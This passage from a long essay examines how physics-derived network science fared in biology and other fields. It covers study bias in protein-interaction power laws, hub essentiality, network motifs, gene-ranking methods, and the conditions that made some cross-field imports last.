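*Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* (Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues, 2024) combined 41,862 studies into one map of 471,693 interactions among 17,865 human proteins. The combined map passed a goodness-of-fit test for a power law (p = 0.35). But among individual studies that reported at least 200 interactions, about 3.5 times as many failed as passed. Merging 300 randomly chosen studies that had each failed produced a map that passed 83% of the time. The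 number of times each protein had served as bait also followed a power law.

They then simulated a cell in which no proteins bind to one another. The simulation had 16,777 proteins, used each one as bait as often as the real experiments had, and gave each tested pair a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false positive. Each experiment therefore added about ten false partners to its bait, so a protein used as bait 100 times would collect nearly 1,000. Every interaction in the resulting map was false, but the map passed the check with the same p-value as the real one, 0.35.

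Nobody thinks that human proteins have no partners, but the simulation shows that a power law in the map is not evidence of one in the cell. In a second set of simulations, Blumenthal and colleagues started from either a scale-free network or a random one. Once the bait method's false-positive rate exceeded a threshold of about 0.6% to 2.5%, depending on the settings, they could no longer tell from the real map which kind of network it had come from. Published estimates of the actual rate are 10% to 40%.

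The simulations are simplified. For example, they assume that proteins with many known partners directly attract more tests, whereas the real influence is less direct. *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies* also found strong signs of study bias, but its model could reproduce the fastest-growing hubs only if the underlying network was scale-free. So the true network may still follow a power law, although current maps are poor evidence for it.

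Correcting for the bias also changes which proteins appear to be hubs. In the raw map, the 50 best-connected proteins were strongly associated with cancer. When Blumenthal and colleagues counted only the times a protein stuck to another protein used as bait, the leading group was chaperones, which help other proteins fold. That is plausible because most human proteins need such help, but two other corrections gave different hubs. A more reliable answer would come from testing all proteins equally, as the HuRI project is trying to do, with methods that produce far fewer false positives.

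Everyday research still relies on the assumption that biological networks are scale-free. WGCNA, a program that finds groups of genes with similar activity, can choose its settings so that the resulting network fits a power law. It had over 17,000 citations by February 2024. In July 2026, *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks*, a paper on how people learn movements, still presented scale-free structure as a principle shared across biology and cited the 43 organisms as evidence.

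## Which uses of network science did biologists keep?

Biologists continued to use networks regardless of how the dispute over power laws turned out. They kept methods for ranking genes, grouping them and analysing small circuits, but mostly gave up the idea that a protein matters because it holds the whole network together. The methods they kept vary in quality. When researchers tested a popular family of these methods on networks with deliberately scrambled links, most performed about as well as they did on the real networks.

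### Removing the hubs

The idea that hubs hold a cell together came from computer simulations. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared a scale-free network with a random one that had no large hubs, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The researchers measured each network's diameter, which they defined as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

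Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the diameter of the scale-free network unchanged, because most of its nodes have few links and hardly any paths run through them. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the diameter, and the network broke into small pieces once about 18% of its nodes had been removed in this order. How the researchers chose the nodes made little difference in the random network, which broke up at about 28%. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved like the scale-free model. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random did not change its diameter, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

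Albert and colleagues suggested that a drug designed to kill a bacterium should target its hubs. Their simulations measured how well a network stays connected, but nobody had shown that cells die when their networks become disconnected. A message can reach its destination by a detour, but a cell that has lost the enzyme for copying its DNA cannot make up for the loss by using a longer path.

*Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (Jeong, Mason and colleagues, 2001) compared a map of 1,870 yeast proteins and 2,240 interactions with records of what happens when researchers delete each gene. A protein is "essential" if the cell cannot live without it. About 21% of the proteins with five or fewer interactions were essential, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15. The second figure is based on only about 11 proteins, or 0.7% of the 1,572 whose deletion effects were known.

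Other researchers found the same tendency in worms and flies, and it became known as the centrality–lethality rule. It also appears in networks that aren't based on physical contact. *Gene networks from DNA microarray data* links yeast genes with similar activity. In its network, 18% of the 5,293 genes were essential, compared with 51% (127 of 251) of the genes with at least 37 links.

### Why are hubs more often essential?

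He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, offered an explanation that does not involve the shape of the network. Suppose a small share α of interactions are essential in themselves. Two yeast proteins called SPT16 and POB3, for example, must bind to each other for the cell to copy its DNA. Losing either one destroys the interaction, so both are essential. A protein with k partners has k chances of taking part in such an interaction. If β is the chance that a protein is essential for some other reason, the probability that it is essential is

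P = 1 − (1 − α)^k(1 − β).

To estimate α, He and Zhang counted the interactions between essential proteins in a map of 4,126 proteins and 7,356 interactions. They found 807, but some would occur by chance, particularly because essential proteins tend to have many partners. They therefore needed a null model that kept each protein's number of partners. The usual method takes two links, A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, which changes the proteins' partners but not how many each has. After enough swaps, the network has the same hubs but otherwise random links.

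In 10,000 networks rewired in this way, the average number of interactions between essential proteins was 593, and none had more than 807. The excess of 214 is 2.9% of all interactions, which He and Zhang took as α. They estimated β at 12.6%. With these values, a protein with one partner has a 15% chance of being essential and a protein with ten partners a 35% chance, close to the observed figures. The formula also implies that 12.6% of proteins with no partners should be essential, which is close to the 11.9% found among 1,952 yeast proteins outside the map with no known partners.

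Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, tested both explanations on six yeast networks. If cells die because their networks break into pieces, removing the essential proteins should do more damage than removing nonessential proteins with the same degrees, but it did not. In one network, the largest connected piece held 51.9% of the nodes after the essential proteins were removed and 50.4% after the nonessential ones were. The largest difference in the six networks was opposite to the prediction, with 68.5% left after removing the essential proteins and 62.5% after removing the others.

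He and Zhang's explanation failed a different test. Their model places essential interactions at random, so if two proteins don't bind to each other, sharing partners should not make them more likely to match, meaning that both are essential or both are nonessential. In the same network, Zotenko and colleagues found 1,849 non-binding pairs that shared at least three partners. The proteins matched in 1,135 of these pairs, while the model predicted about 940.

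They proposed that essential proteins come in dense groups that do a vital job together, such as building ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. A protein in a large group has many partners because of the group's size, and it is essential because the cell needs the group's work. Among hubs outside these groups, only 13% to 35% were essential, depending on the network. This result is partly circular, because they had used essentiality to pick out the groups. To check for this, they shuffled the "essential" labels at random among proteins with the same number of partners and repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times. In one network, an average of 43% of the hubs outside the groups were then essential, compared with 26% in the real data, so the selection procedure cannot account for the whole result. Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, also found that essentiality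 belongs to groups of proteins more than to individual hubs.

The rule that proteins with more interactions are more likely to be essential is weak in some maps. Two-hybrid screening tests whether pairs of proteins touch directly. Zotenko and colleagues found only a slight correlation between degree, the number of interactions a protein has, and essentiality in a two-hybrid map. Haiyuan Yu and colleagues, who made a larger two-hybrid map in 2008, reported that a protein's degree was related to how many different traits it affected, but not to whether it was essential. Study bias may explain part of the original pattern, because essential proteins attract more research. It cannot explain all of it, because the rule also holds in a map from systematic experiments that pull whole protein complexes out of the cell. Members of a large complex would be expected to look like hubs in those experiments.

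### Date hubs and party hubs

In 2004 Jing-Dong Han and colleagues divided the hubs of the yeast network into two kinds. "Party" hubs are active at the same time as most of their partners, and the team thought they organised a single process. "Date" hubs interact with different partners at different times, and the team thought they connected one process with another. They based this on two findings: hubs seemed to fall into two clusters according to how closely their activity matched their partners', and removing the date hubs broke up the network much faster than removing the party hubs.

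The names caught on, but critics soon disputed the result after failing to find the two kinds in larger data sets. Bertin, Simonis and colleagues (2007), who included several of the original researchers, then defended the distinction with an updated map in *Confirmation of Organized Modularity in the Yeast Interactome*. In the same issue, Batada, Reguly and colleagues (2007) replied in *Still Stratus Not Altocumulus* that the claimed differences were missing from the updated map as well.

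In *Revisiting Date and Party Hubs*, Agarwal, Deane and colleagues (2010) traced the differences to a handful of very central proteins that had made date hubs as a class look important. The original map had 91 date hubs and 108 party hubs. When they removed every date hub except one, SPC24, most of the difference between the two kinds disappeared. In the updated map, sparing 10 of the 306 date hubs had the same effect. The mismatch between these few proteins' activity and that of their partners was not unusually large.

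In human data, the two clusters also depended on which program the researchers used to standardise the measurements of gene activity, and a statistical test showed no significant evidence of more than one cluster. The classification of hubs depended heavily on the type of experiment. All 259 hubs in a two-hybrid map counted as date hubs, but only 56 of the 186 in a map of protein complexes did. Combining both types of map could therefore split the hubs into two groups.

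The measurement behind the distinction is somewhat useful even without the two classes. *Simple Topological Features Reflect Dynamics and Modularity in Protein Interaction Networks* (2013) found that yeast hubs whose activity matches their partners' more closely are more often essential, as one would expect if essential proteins work in groups.

### Counting network motifs

Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel studied much smaller patterns. In *Network Motifs* (2002), Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues examined networks whose links have a direction, such as those in which one gene's protein switches another gene on or off. Three connected nodes can form 13 patterns in such networks. In one, the feed-forward loop, X controls Y, and both control Z.

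Milo and colleagues found 40 feed-forward loops in the gene network of *E. coli*, which had 424 nodes and 519 links. They compared it with 1,000 rewired networks in which every node kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing links. These contained seven loops on average, with a standard deviation of three. The loop was also unusually common in yeast (70, compared with 11 expected) and among the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* (125, compared with 90). Milo and colleagues called such patterns motifs, and suggested that information-processing networks share some motifs because they face similar design constraints. The loop was rarer than expected in food webs, where energy passes from prey to predator.

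Inferring good design from common patterns depends on the null model. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, pointed out that a worm's nerve cells connect mostly to their neighbours, whereas the null model rewires them without regard to distance. If cell X is linked to Y and Z because both are nearby, then Y and Z are probably close to each other too, so they are likely to be linked and complete a triangle.

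They illustrated this with a network of 900 nodes on a square grid, in which the chance of a link between two nodes fell with the distance between them. No pattern in this network was favoured for its usefulness. Yet Milo's test found the feed-forward loop significantly overrepresented, along with two four-node patterns that it had also found in the worm. They also grew networks by preferential attachment, which had too many loops when links ran from older nodes to newer ones and too few when the directions were random.

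So the count could reject the idea that a network's links are random apart from the number at each node, which few biologists would have believed. It could not show that natural selection favoured the loops. Geometry does not fully explain the result either, since *An Analytical Approach to Network Motif Detection in Samples of Networks* (2012) describes a test in which real networks generally differed from random ones laid out in space. But *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (2005) compared organisms and found that the genes in a motif were no more likely to survive together than genes in ordinary patterns. Rarity is not evidence against usefulness, since selection could preserve a circuit with an essential role even if the same pattern occurred nowhere else, as *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* (2008) notes.

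### Testing a motif in living bacteria

Alon's group had also worked out what a feed-forward loop might do. Suppose gene Z switches on only when the proteins of both X and Y are active. A signal activates X, and the cell begins to make protein Y. If Y is stable and the cell starts with none, the amount after time t is

Y(t) = Y_max(1 − 2^(−t/τ)),

where τ is the time a cell takes to grow and divide. Z stays off until Y reaches a threshold. If the threshold is half of Y_max, the delay is one cell generation, and if it is a quarter, the delay is about 0.4 generations. A signal that ends sooner has no effect on Z. When the signal stops, however, X becomes inactive and Z switches off without waiting for Y to disappear. The loop should therefore cause a delay in one direction only.

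*E. coli* uses such a loop to digest the sugar arabinose, and *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* (2010) describes it gene by gene. X is a protein called CRP, which becomes active when glucose, the preferred food, runs out. Y is AraC, which also needs arabinose to work, and Z is a set of genes for absorbing and breaking down arabinose. In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) used a fluorescent protein to track the genes' activity in the bacteria while switching the signal for missing glucose on and off. As predicted, the genes responded late when the signal came on and promptly when it went off. A bacterium with this circuit does not start making new enzymes every time glucose briefly runs low.

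A second experiment tested the other common type of feed-forward loop, in which X activates Z but Y represses it. Z can start at full speed before Y slows it down, so it should reach its final level sooner. *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* (Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2006) found that the genes for digesting galactose reached half their final level in 0.34 generations. The lactose genes, which have no such loop, took more than one generation. When the researchers deleted the site where the repressor attaches to the galactose genes, those genes also took about one generation.

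These experiments settled more than the counts did because they changed only the loop. Researchers who count loops can only compare a real network with the alternatives somebody has thought of, and critics can always suggest another. Deleting the binding site removed the proposed cause, so the acceleration would have survived if it had come from one of the many other interactions around the galactose genes. The result also doesn't depend on how common feed-forward loops are.

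The experiments cannot show whether evolution favoured the loops because of these effects, and results from two sugar systems do not establish what all the others do. In the few cases that the 2005 assessment examined in detail, the main steps in processing a signal took place elsewhere in the cell. But biologists can now treat the loop as a circuit with known behaviour and look for that behaviour in a new system. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, a theoretical account of how genes respond to signals, devotes a section to the loop's delays.

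### Ranking genes with a random walk

Geneticists often know that a disease gene lies in a stretch of DNA with a hundred or more genes, and have to decide which to study first. Proteins that work together often cause the same disease when they fail, so a gene close to known disease genes in the protein interaction network is a good candidate. Network propagation scores genes by this closeness.

A common version is the random walk with restart. An imaginary walker starts at a known disease gene. At each step it either follows a randomly chosen link or, with probability r, jumps back to the start. The score of a gene is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. In symbols,

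p(t + 1) = (1 − r)W p(t) + r p(0).

Here p(t) lists the probability of finding the walker at each gene after t steps, and p(0) lists the starting probabilities. The table W divides each gene's probability equally among its partners. Google's original method for ranking web pages used nearly the same calculation.

Suppose gene A is known to cause a disease, and B, C and D are candidates. A is linked to B and C, B is also linked to C, and C is also linked to D. Let r be 0.5. After one step the walker is at A with probability 0.5 and at B or C with probability 0.25 each. After many steps the probabilities stop changing, and A has 0.58. The candidates have the scores in the third column:

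| Gene | Partners | Score when the walker restarts at A | Score when it restarts anywhere | First score divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, C | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| C | A, B, D | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| D | C | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

C ranks first, although B is also a direct partner of A. C has more links, so the walker reaches it more often wherever the walk starts. The fourth column measures this advantage by letting the walker restart at any of the four genes with equal probability. Dividing each gene's score by its value in that column puts B first. Which ranking is better depends partly on whether C really has more partners or has only been studied more.

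In 2008 Sebastian Köhler and colleagues tested the method on diseases with several known genes. They hid one gene at a time among about a hundred neighbours on the same stretch of DNA, and the random walk was considerably better at finding it than methods that used only direct partners or shortest paths. The test is useful but optimistic, because biologists may have mapped some of a gene's interactions after learning that it caused a disease. Predicting genes that nobody has yet connected with a disease is harder.

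A careful user therefore compares the scores with those from a null model. *Comprehensive data resources and analytical tools for pathological association*, a study of an enzyme family's role in cancer, repeated the walk on networks with randomly permuted links. It kept only the genes that scored significantly higher in the real network than in the permuted ones (p < 0.05).

### Grouping genes by activity

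WGCNA, the program that groups genes with similar activity, works from measurements of gene activity in many samples, such as tissue from different patients, so it needs no map of protein contacts. It calculates the correlation between every pair of genes and raises it to a power β to get the strength of their link. With β at 6, a correlation of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.53, while a correlation of 0.45 gives only 0.008, so weak correlations, many of which are noise, have little influence. The program groups genes that have strong links to one another and to the same other genes, and summarises each group's activity in a single number per sample. A researcher can then check whether that number is higher in patients than in healthy people.

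Researchers use the scale-free assumption when they choose β. The standard procedure tries a range of powers and recommends the lowest one at which the network's degree distribution is close enough to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Such a line is weak evidence of a power law, and few biologists would now defend the reason for looking for one. But the program's developers also give fallback values of β, based on the number of samples, for data that fail this test at every power. The groups can be useful even if the network doesn't follow a power law. A biologist can test a group by measuring the same genes in new patients and checking whether they still rise and fall together. It is also wise to repeat the analysis with other values of β, since a group that appears at only one value may be a result of that choice.

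### Do disease modules need the real links?

Barabási and others extended the idea behind network propagation to whole diseases. They proposed that the genes involved in a disease tend to lie close together in the protein network and form a "disease module". Many programs search for these modules by combining a map of protein interactions with measurements of gene activity in patients, then looking for connected groups of proteins whose genes are unusually active or inactive in the disease.

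In *On the limits of active module identification* (2021), Lazareva, Baumbach and colleagues tested whether the map helps these programs at all. They ran widely used programs on real protein networks and on randomised ones. *On the limits of graph neural networks for the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (2022), which used their methods, describes two ways of randomising. One keeps the shape of the network and shuffles the proteins' names, so a protein that was a hub may end up with a single partner. The other rewires the links but keeps each protein's degree, as He and Zhang had done.

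Only one program, the recent DOMINO, found modules in the real networks that were more biologically meaningful than those from random networks with the same degrees. The other programs' results depended mainly on how many partners each protein had, and hardly at all on which partners they were. This kind of failure is easy to miss because, due to study bias, many of the hubs on the map are well-known disease proteins. A program that mostly picks hubs will therefore return a list full of plausible disease genes, even if every link in its map is wrong.

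Running the programs on rewired networks was a severe test, and it was easy for anyone who could already run them on real ones. Yet the programs had been in wide use for years before anyone published a systematic comparison.

*A network embedding approach to identify active modules in biological interaction networks* (2023) tested how well several programs could find a known module of 10 or 20 genes. On dense networks, two of them, COSINE and DIAMOnD, scored lower than a baseline that ignored the network and used only the statistical evidence for each gene separately. COSINE's modules typically contained more than 150 genes. The paper's own method, AMINE, did best, though its score also fell, from 0.76 on sparse networks to just over 0.5 on dense ones (a perfect score is 1). Developers who design both a method and its test have an advantage, but that does not explain why the established programs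 lost to the baseline.

A newer test looks more favourable. *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow* (2026) rewired networks in the same way and measured each module's overlap with the original, which is the number of genes in both divided by the number in either. For most programs, the overlap was above 0.9 when one of the known disease genes they started from was left out, but below 0.3 when the network was rewired. So none of the programs relied on degree alone. DOMINO again relied on it least, but dependence on degree increased in larger networks.

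The two findings are compatible because changing the links can completely change a program's list of genes without making the list more or less useful. The 2026 test shows that the real links affect which genes a program selects, while Lazareva and colleagues asked whether the selected genes were any better.

### Finding drugs and choosing maps

In the best-known attempt to find drugs with these methods, Deisy Morselli Gysi, Barabási and colleagues ranked 6,340 drugs in 2021 as possible treatments for COVID-19. They used several ranking methods, including network propagation and the distance in the protein network between a drug's targets and the human proteins that the virus binds. No single method was reliable on every measure, but a combined ranking did better. When the team tested top-ranked drugs in human cells, 62% worked against the virus, compared with 0.8% in screens without such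 a ranking.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The team also had results for 918 drugs screened in monkey cells, and 77 of those, or 8.4%, reduced infection. That is about ten times the 0.8% baseline, so the hit rate depends on the choice of drugs, the type of cell and what counts as a hit. A fairer test would run the same experiment on the network's choices and on an equal number of drugs chosen by experienced virologists. Even a drug that works in cells may not work in patients. Hydroxychloroquine stopped the virus in monkey cells but failed in large clinical trials.

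Benchmarks also help researchers choose which network to use. In 2025 Sarah Wright, Trey Ideker and colleagues compared 45 human networks and found that large ones which combine many types of evidence were best at identifying disease genes. Smaller, more selective networks were often better at predicting new interactions. Some of the large networks also link genes that scientific papers often mention together, which may give them an advantage with well-studied diseases. The study compared networks only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them adds to genetic evidence alone.

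A large protein network can be useful even if many of the proteins it links don't touch. *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* reports that public databases list about 200,000 pairs of yeast proteins, although estimates of the true number of direct contacts range from 20,000 to 40,000. Yet more than half of the true contacts are still undiscovered. Many of the extra pairs are probably proteins that belong to the same large complex without touching. Such pairs would mislead someone studying how the complex fits together, but they may help someone looking for disease genes, because damage to any part of a complex can stop all of it from working.

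## Which conditions separated lasting imports from hype?

The HIV model and WGCNA, the program that groups genes by activity, proved useful for different reasons. Researchers tested the HIV model's assumptions in patients. WGCNA assumes that gene networks are scale-free, which is doubtful, but biologists can check the groups it finds without relying on that assumption. So a condition that explains one success may be missing from another.

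The table compares eleven imports on seven conditions. The first six imports changed practice in their host fields. The last five had little effect there, or their main claim failed or remains unsupported. The "assumption" column shows whether the model's key assumption is true in the host field, and the "null model" column shows whether the result passed a comparison with a model that lacks the proposed cause. Many entries are debatable, so no conclusion should depend on a single one.

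| Import | Existing question | Dense, direct data | True assumption | Null model | Host specialists | Usable tool or number | Costly errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning correlation matrices | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In use |
| Square-root impact law | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | In use, cause disputed |
| Bank contagion models | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | In use, predictions unproven |
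| HIV dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changed treatment |
| Feed-forward loops | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In use |
| WGCNA | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | In use |
| Random exchange of money | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Little used |
| Minority Game | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Little used outside physics |
| Santa Fe stock market | Yes | Partly | Unknown | No | Yes | No | No | Main result failed |
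| Kauffman's cell types | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Prediction failed |
| Scale-free protein networks | Partly | No | Unknown | No | Yes | Partly | No | Law unsupported |

### What separates the two groups?

The clearest difference is that lasting imports usually produced results people in the field could use. Traders needed an impact curve, and doctors needed to know how fast HIV multiplied. Kauffman's square-root rule also gave a number, but no biologist had a decision that depended on it. The main exception is Arthur's lock-in, which economists teach widely even though it is closer to an outlook than a tool. A usable output is also not enough on its own. Knowing the date of the next crash would be very useful, but Sornette's forecasts were never shown to beat a simple rule.

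Specialists from the host field took part in all six successful imports. Ho's group supplied the patients for the HIV work, and central bankers helped build the contagion models. But specialists also took part in three of the five other imports. Arrow's backing, for example, did not win economists over to the Santa Fe programme, and biologists co-wrote the early papers on scale-free networks in cells. Specialists can point out that their field has already answered a question, but they can be as excited by a weak result as anyone else.

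Whether an import had data that bore directly on its central claim also separates the two groups fairly well. None of the five less successful imports had such data. The Minority Game came from the same years as the work on correlations and could be compared with the same plentiful share prices, but prices do not reveal how traders choose. The quantity of data matters less. Perelson's team took only 15 measurements from each patient, but they bore directly on how fast the body cleared the virus. Correlation cleaning is useful precisely because there are too few returns to estimate each correlation well, and researchers can still use new returns to test whether the cleaned matrix estimates risk better.

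The null-model column partly repeats the definition of success, because a result that has failed a severe test does not count as successful. The column is more informative about adoption, where it shows that fields can adopt a method without this kind of test. Biologists used disease-module programs for years before anyone systematically ran them on rewired networks, and regulators use contagion models that nobody has compared with a ranking by capital alone. Alon's group did run such a test on the feed-forward loop, by deleting a binding site to create a null model in living bacteria.

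Errors had serious consequences only in the successful imports, most clearly in finance and medicine. However, the theory of feed-forward loops passed its experiments even though nobody would have lost money or patients if it had been wrong. Biologists could test it by changing the circuit and watching what happened. The consequences of error seem to matter most where an experiment is impossible.

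Whether the field was already asking the question is the weakest of the seven conditions. Economists had studied inequality long before physicists treated money like energy, and that did not make the physicists' model any better. Few biologists had asked what a feed-forward loop did before Alon's group counted them, yet that import lasted. Specialists are more likely to read a paper on a familiar question, but the familiarity doesn't make its answer much more likely to be right.

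### When does a model need fresh justification?

Philosophers of science have mostly studied the remaining condition, that the assumption is true. Humphreys requires a model's assumptions to hold in the new field and gives an example of checking one directly. In 2005 Sidney Redner tested preferential attachment on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and confirmed it for papers with up to 100 citations. Humphreys complains that many other users of the model skip this check and rely on the impression that popular nodes gain more links.

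Sometimes a theory can justify moving a model to a new field. *Model templates within and between disciplines* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) traces the Ising model from magnets to fluids and then to social life. In the fluid version, each unit is a small region that is "up" if it contains a molecule and "down" if it is empty. Physicists can explain why this works using renormalisation, which roughly means repeatedly replacing each small block of units with one unit that represents the block's average. If two systems become alike under this treatment, universality applies to them near their critical points.

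Nobody has done this for a city. In one social version of the model, residents of two ethnic groups replace the up and down units, and tolerance replaces temperature. Below a critical tolerance, the groups separate completely. But Knuuttila and Loettgers point out that other quantities in the physical theory, such as specific heat, have no clear social counterpart. They conclude that the model merely reproduces the herding built into its assumptions.

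They have a similar complaint about a model of economic expectations. People surveyed each month say whether they expect the economy to get better, stay the same or get worse, and the model assumes that they tend to agree with their neighbours. When the strength of this influence is 1.68 in the model's units, the simulated answers fluctuate much as the real ones do. This does not show that people copy one another, because they may all be reacting to the same news. A suitable null model would include the news and leave out the copying.

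*Models on the Move* (Bradley and Thébault, 2019) distinguishes between extending a model and reinterpreting it. Economists extended their own theory when they explained the growth of cities. The firms in the new models were still trying to make a profit, so the economists had to show only that their usual assumptions held in the new setting. When physicists used models of molecules to represent people, they were reinterpreting the models and needed a new justification for every simplification.

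One such simplification is that molecules collide two at a time. This is nearly true of a thin gas, where three molecules seldom meet at once. An economy has no comparable density, so the argument for gases doesn't apply there. Bradley and Thébault suggest that a deal among many people might break down into payments between pairs. They add that even the fiercest economist critics missed this assumption, probably because mainstream economics often makes it too. They ask critics not to reject a model for losing its old justification until someone has tried to find a new one. That is fair in general, but for the exchange of money, a good argument for pairs would still leave the assumptions of reversible payments and a fixed money supply, which have worse problems.

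Their more successful example comes from linguistics. In 2012 a team adapted a program for tracing virus outbreaks to look for the homeland of the Indo-European languages, replacing genes with basic vocabulary from 103 ancient and modern languages. Languages borrow words from one another, which can make them look more closely related than they are. The team removed known borrowings and used simulations to show that the method still worked if the remaining ones were not too common. It also tried the method on the Romance languages, whose origin is known, and got Rome. According to Bradley and Thébault, it probably helped that the team included people trained in historical linguistics.

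The program strongly favoured Anatolia, in modern Turkey, over the steppe north of the Black Sea. But in 2015 four linguists at Berkeley used a similar method and required certain ancient languages, such as Latin, to be direct ancestors of modern ones. Their dates favoured the steppe. The 2012 team had defended its assumption about borrowing well, but the answer also depended on whether those ancient languages were treated as direct ancestors.

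A tool needs a different kind of justification. Simulated annealing is a computing method named after a treatment for metals. In their 2023 paper, Knuuttila and Loettgers describe its use on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 3 × 10⁶² for 50 cities, so no computer can try them all. The program makes small random changes to a route. At first it often accepts changes that lengthen the route, which stops it from getting stuck too early, and it accepts fewer of them as an imaginary temperature falls. The problem does not have to resemble the physics of metals, because anyone can add up the distances and see whether the route is short. The same reasoning applies to weighted gene co-expression network analysis (WGCNA).

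### Which conditions are necessary?

An imported explanation seems to need a true key assumption and direct data. An imported tool doesn't need the assumption to be true if it works on cases that weren't used to build it. Either way, someone has to run a test that the import could fail. Adoption seems to require only an output that people in the host field can use.

Specialists in the host field, serious consequences for errors, and an existing question all help an import last, because they make it more likely that someone will notice a mistake or read the result. But none of these conditions prevents failure, and some imports lasted even though errors had no serious consequences.

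Several conditions may also be effects of success. Specialists join projects that look promising. People can lose money on a formula only once they trade with it, so errors cost more as adoption grows. Success also brings better data and more convenient software. The order of events helps separate causes from effects. Ho's patients were part of the HIV work from the beginning, so its success cannot have caused their involvement. Work on correlation matrices began with the physicists' papers in 1999, and economists and statisticians did much of the refinement later, so their interest may have been partly a response to promising results.

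Eleven imports are not enough to establish the ranking, partly because several of the conditions tend to occur together. Finance, for example, has both dense data and costly errors, so the finance cases alone can't show which matters more.

### Resistance, new data and fashion

Economists' resistance probably slowed the spread of large simulations, and econophysicists sometimes blamed it for their own lack of influence. But resistance cannot explain which results were wrong. Kauffman's prediction failed when mathematicians counted the attractors properly, and a group at the Santa Fe Institute itself undermined the main evidence for the edge of chaos. Economists also accepted some unfamiliar ideas, such as random traders and switching between forecasting rules.

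New data explain the timing better. Physicists could measure price changes precisely once exchanges began to sell their records, and biologists could draw protein networks once they had large sets of interactions. But the new data did not support every import. The Tokyo records confirmed the order-splitting theory and contradicted two theories of price impact. Better data are therefore more a way to test imports than a rival explanation for why some lasted, and a field that lacks them may go on using good and bad ideas side by side.

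Fashion strongly affected how much people worked on a subject. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?*, Shalizi reports that 25 papers on the physicists' main preprint server had "market" in their abstracts in 1998, and 108 did in 2001, shortly after the boom in technology shares. The number fell to 79 in 2004 and rose again to 124 in 2006. Shalizi suspects that physicists became obsessed with the stock market when everyone else did. He also mentions that universities were training far more physicists than they could employ, and that taking familiar methods to a new subject is easier than starting again from the basics.

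He admits he has no systematic evidence for this. The counts do not account for the server's growth, and by 2006 they had exceeded their earlier peak. More importantly, fashion does not explain why some of this work lasted. The Minority Game and the work on correlation matrices appeared within two years of each other and benefited from the same enthusiasm, yet only the correlation work became a standard tool in finance.

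### Do outsiders have more impact?

Studies of citations seem to offer a much larger sample than eleven imports. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in each paper's reference list, they checked whether scientists cited the two together more or less often than expected by chance. They estimated the chance rate by rewiring the citations, much as He and Zhang had rewired protein links, while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same.

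They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were as follows:

| References | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly very familiar pairs | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Mostly less familiar pairs | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers combined a very conventional body of references with a few surprising ones. This is only weak evidence that importers should know the host field's literature, because the measure does not distinguish the host field's conventions from the importer's. A physicist who cites 40 physics papers and two economics papers could also have a mostly conventional list with a few unusual pairs.

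Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied outsiders more directly, using data that included 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They trained a model on earlier work to predict which topics and which cited journals would appear together, and treated unlikely combinations as surprising. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were about four times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations among papers published the same year. Biomedical papers with surprising combinations of topics were about twice as likely.

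They also measured the distance between the journals a team's members usually published in and the journal that published the new paper. About 35% of papers from the longest of these "expeditions" were hits, 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. Distance from the audience predicted hits better than having a mixed team or members with varied careers. They found no significant effect for patents, perhaps because inventors routinely borrow from distant fields.

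Econophysics was also unusual by this measure. A physicist who wrote about share prices in *Physica A* had moved to a new subject but was still addressing physicists. By Shi and Evans's definition, that is a short expedition, and writing for economists would have been a longer one.

Neither study shows that sending scientists into distant fields would produce more discoveries. Shi and Evans had data only on published papers, so their comparison leaves out outsiders whose work was never published. Perhaps editors accept strange papers from outsiders only when the results are unusually good. However, according to *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review by an anonymous referee, the study it assesses found that impact falls as scientists move further from their own earlier work. The referee thought the timing of rewards might partly explain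 this, and questioned using journals to represent fields. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* also cites an evaluation of Dutch physics programmes in which the more interdisciplinary ones had fewer citations, though the gap shrank when the evaluators used relative measures of impact.

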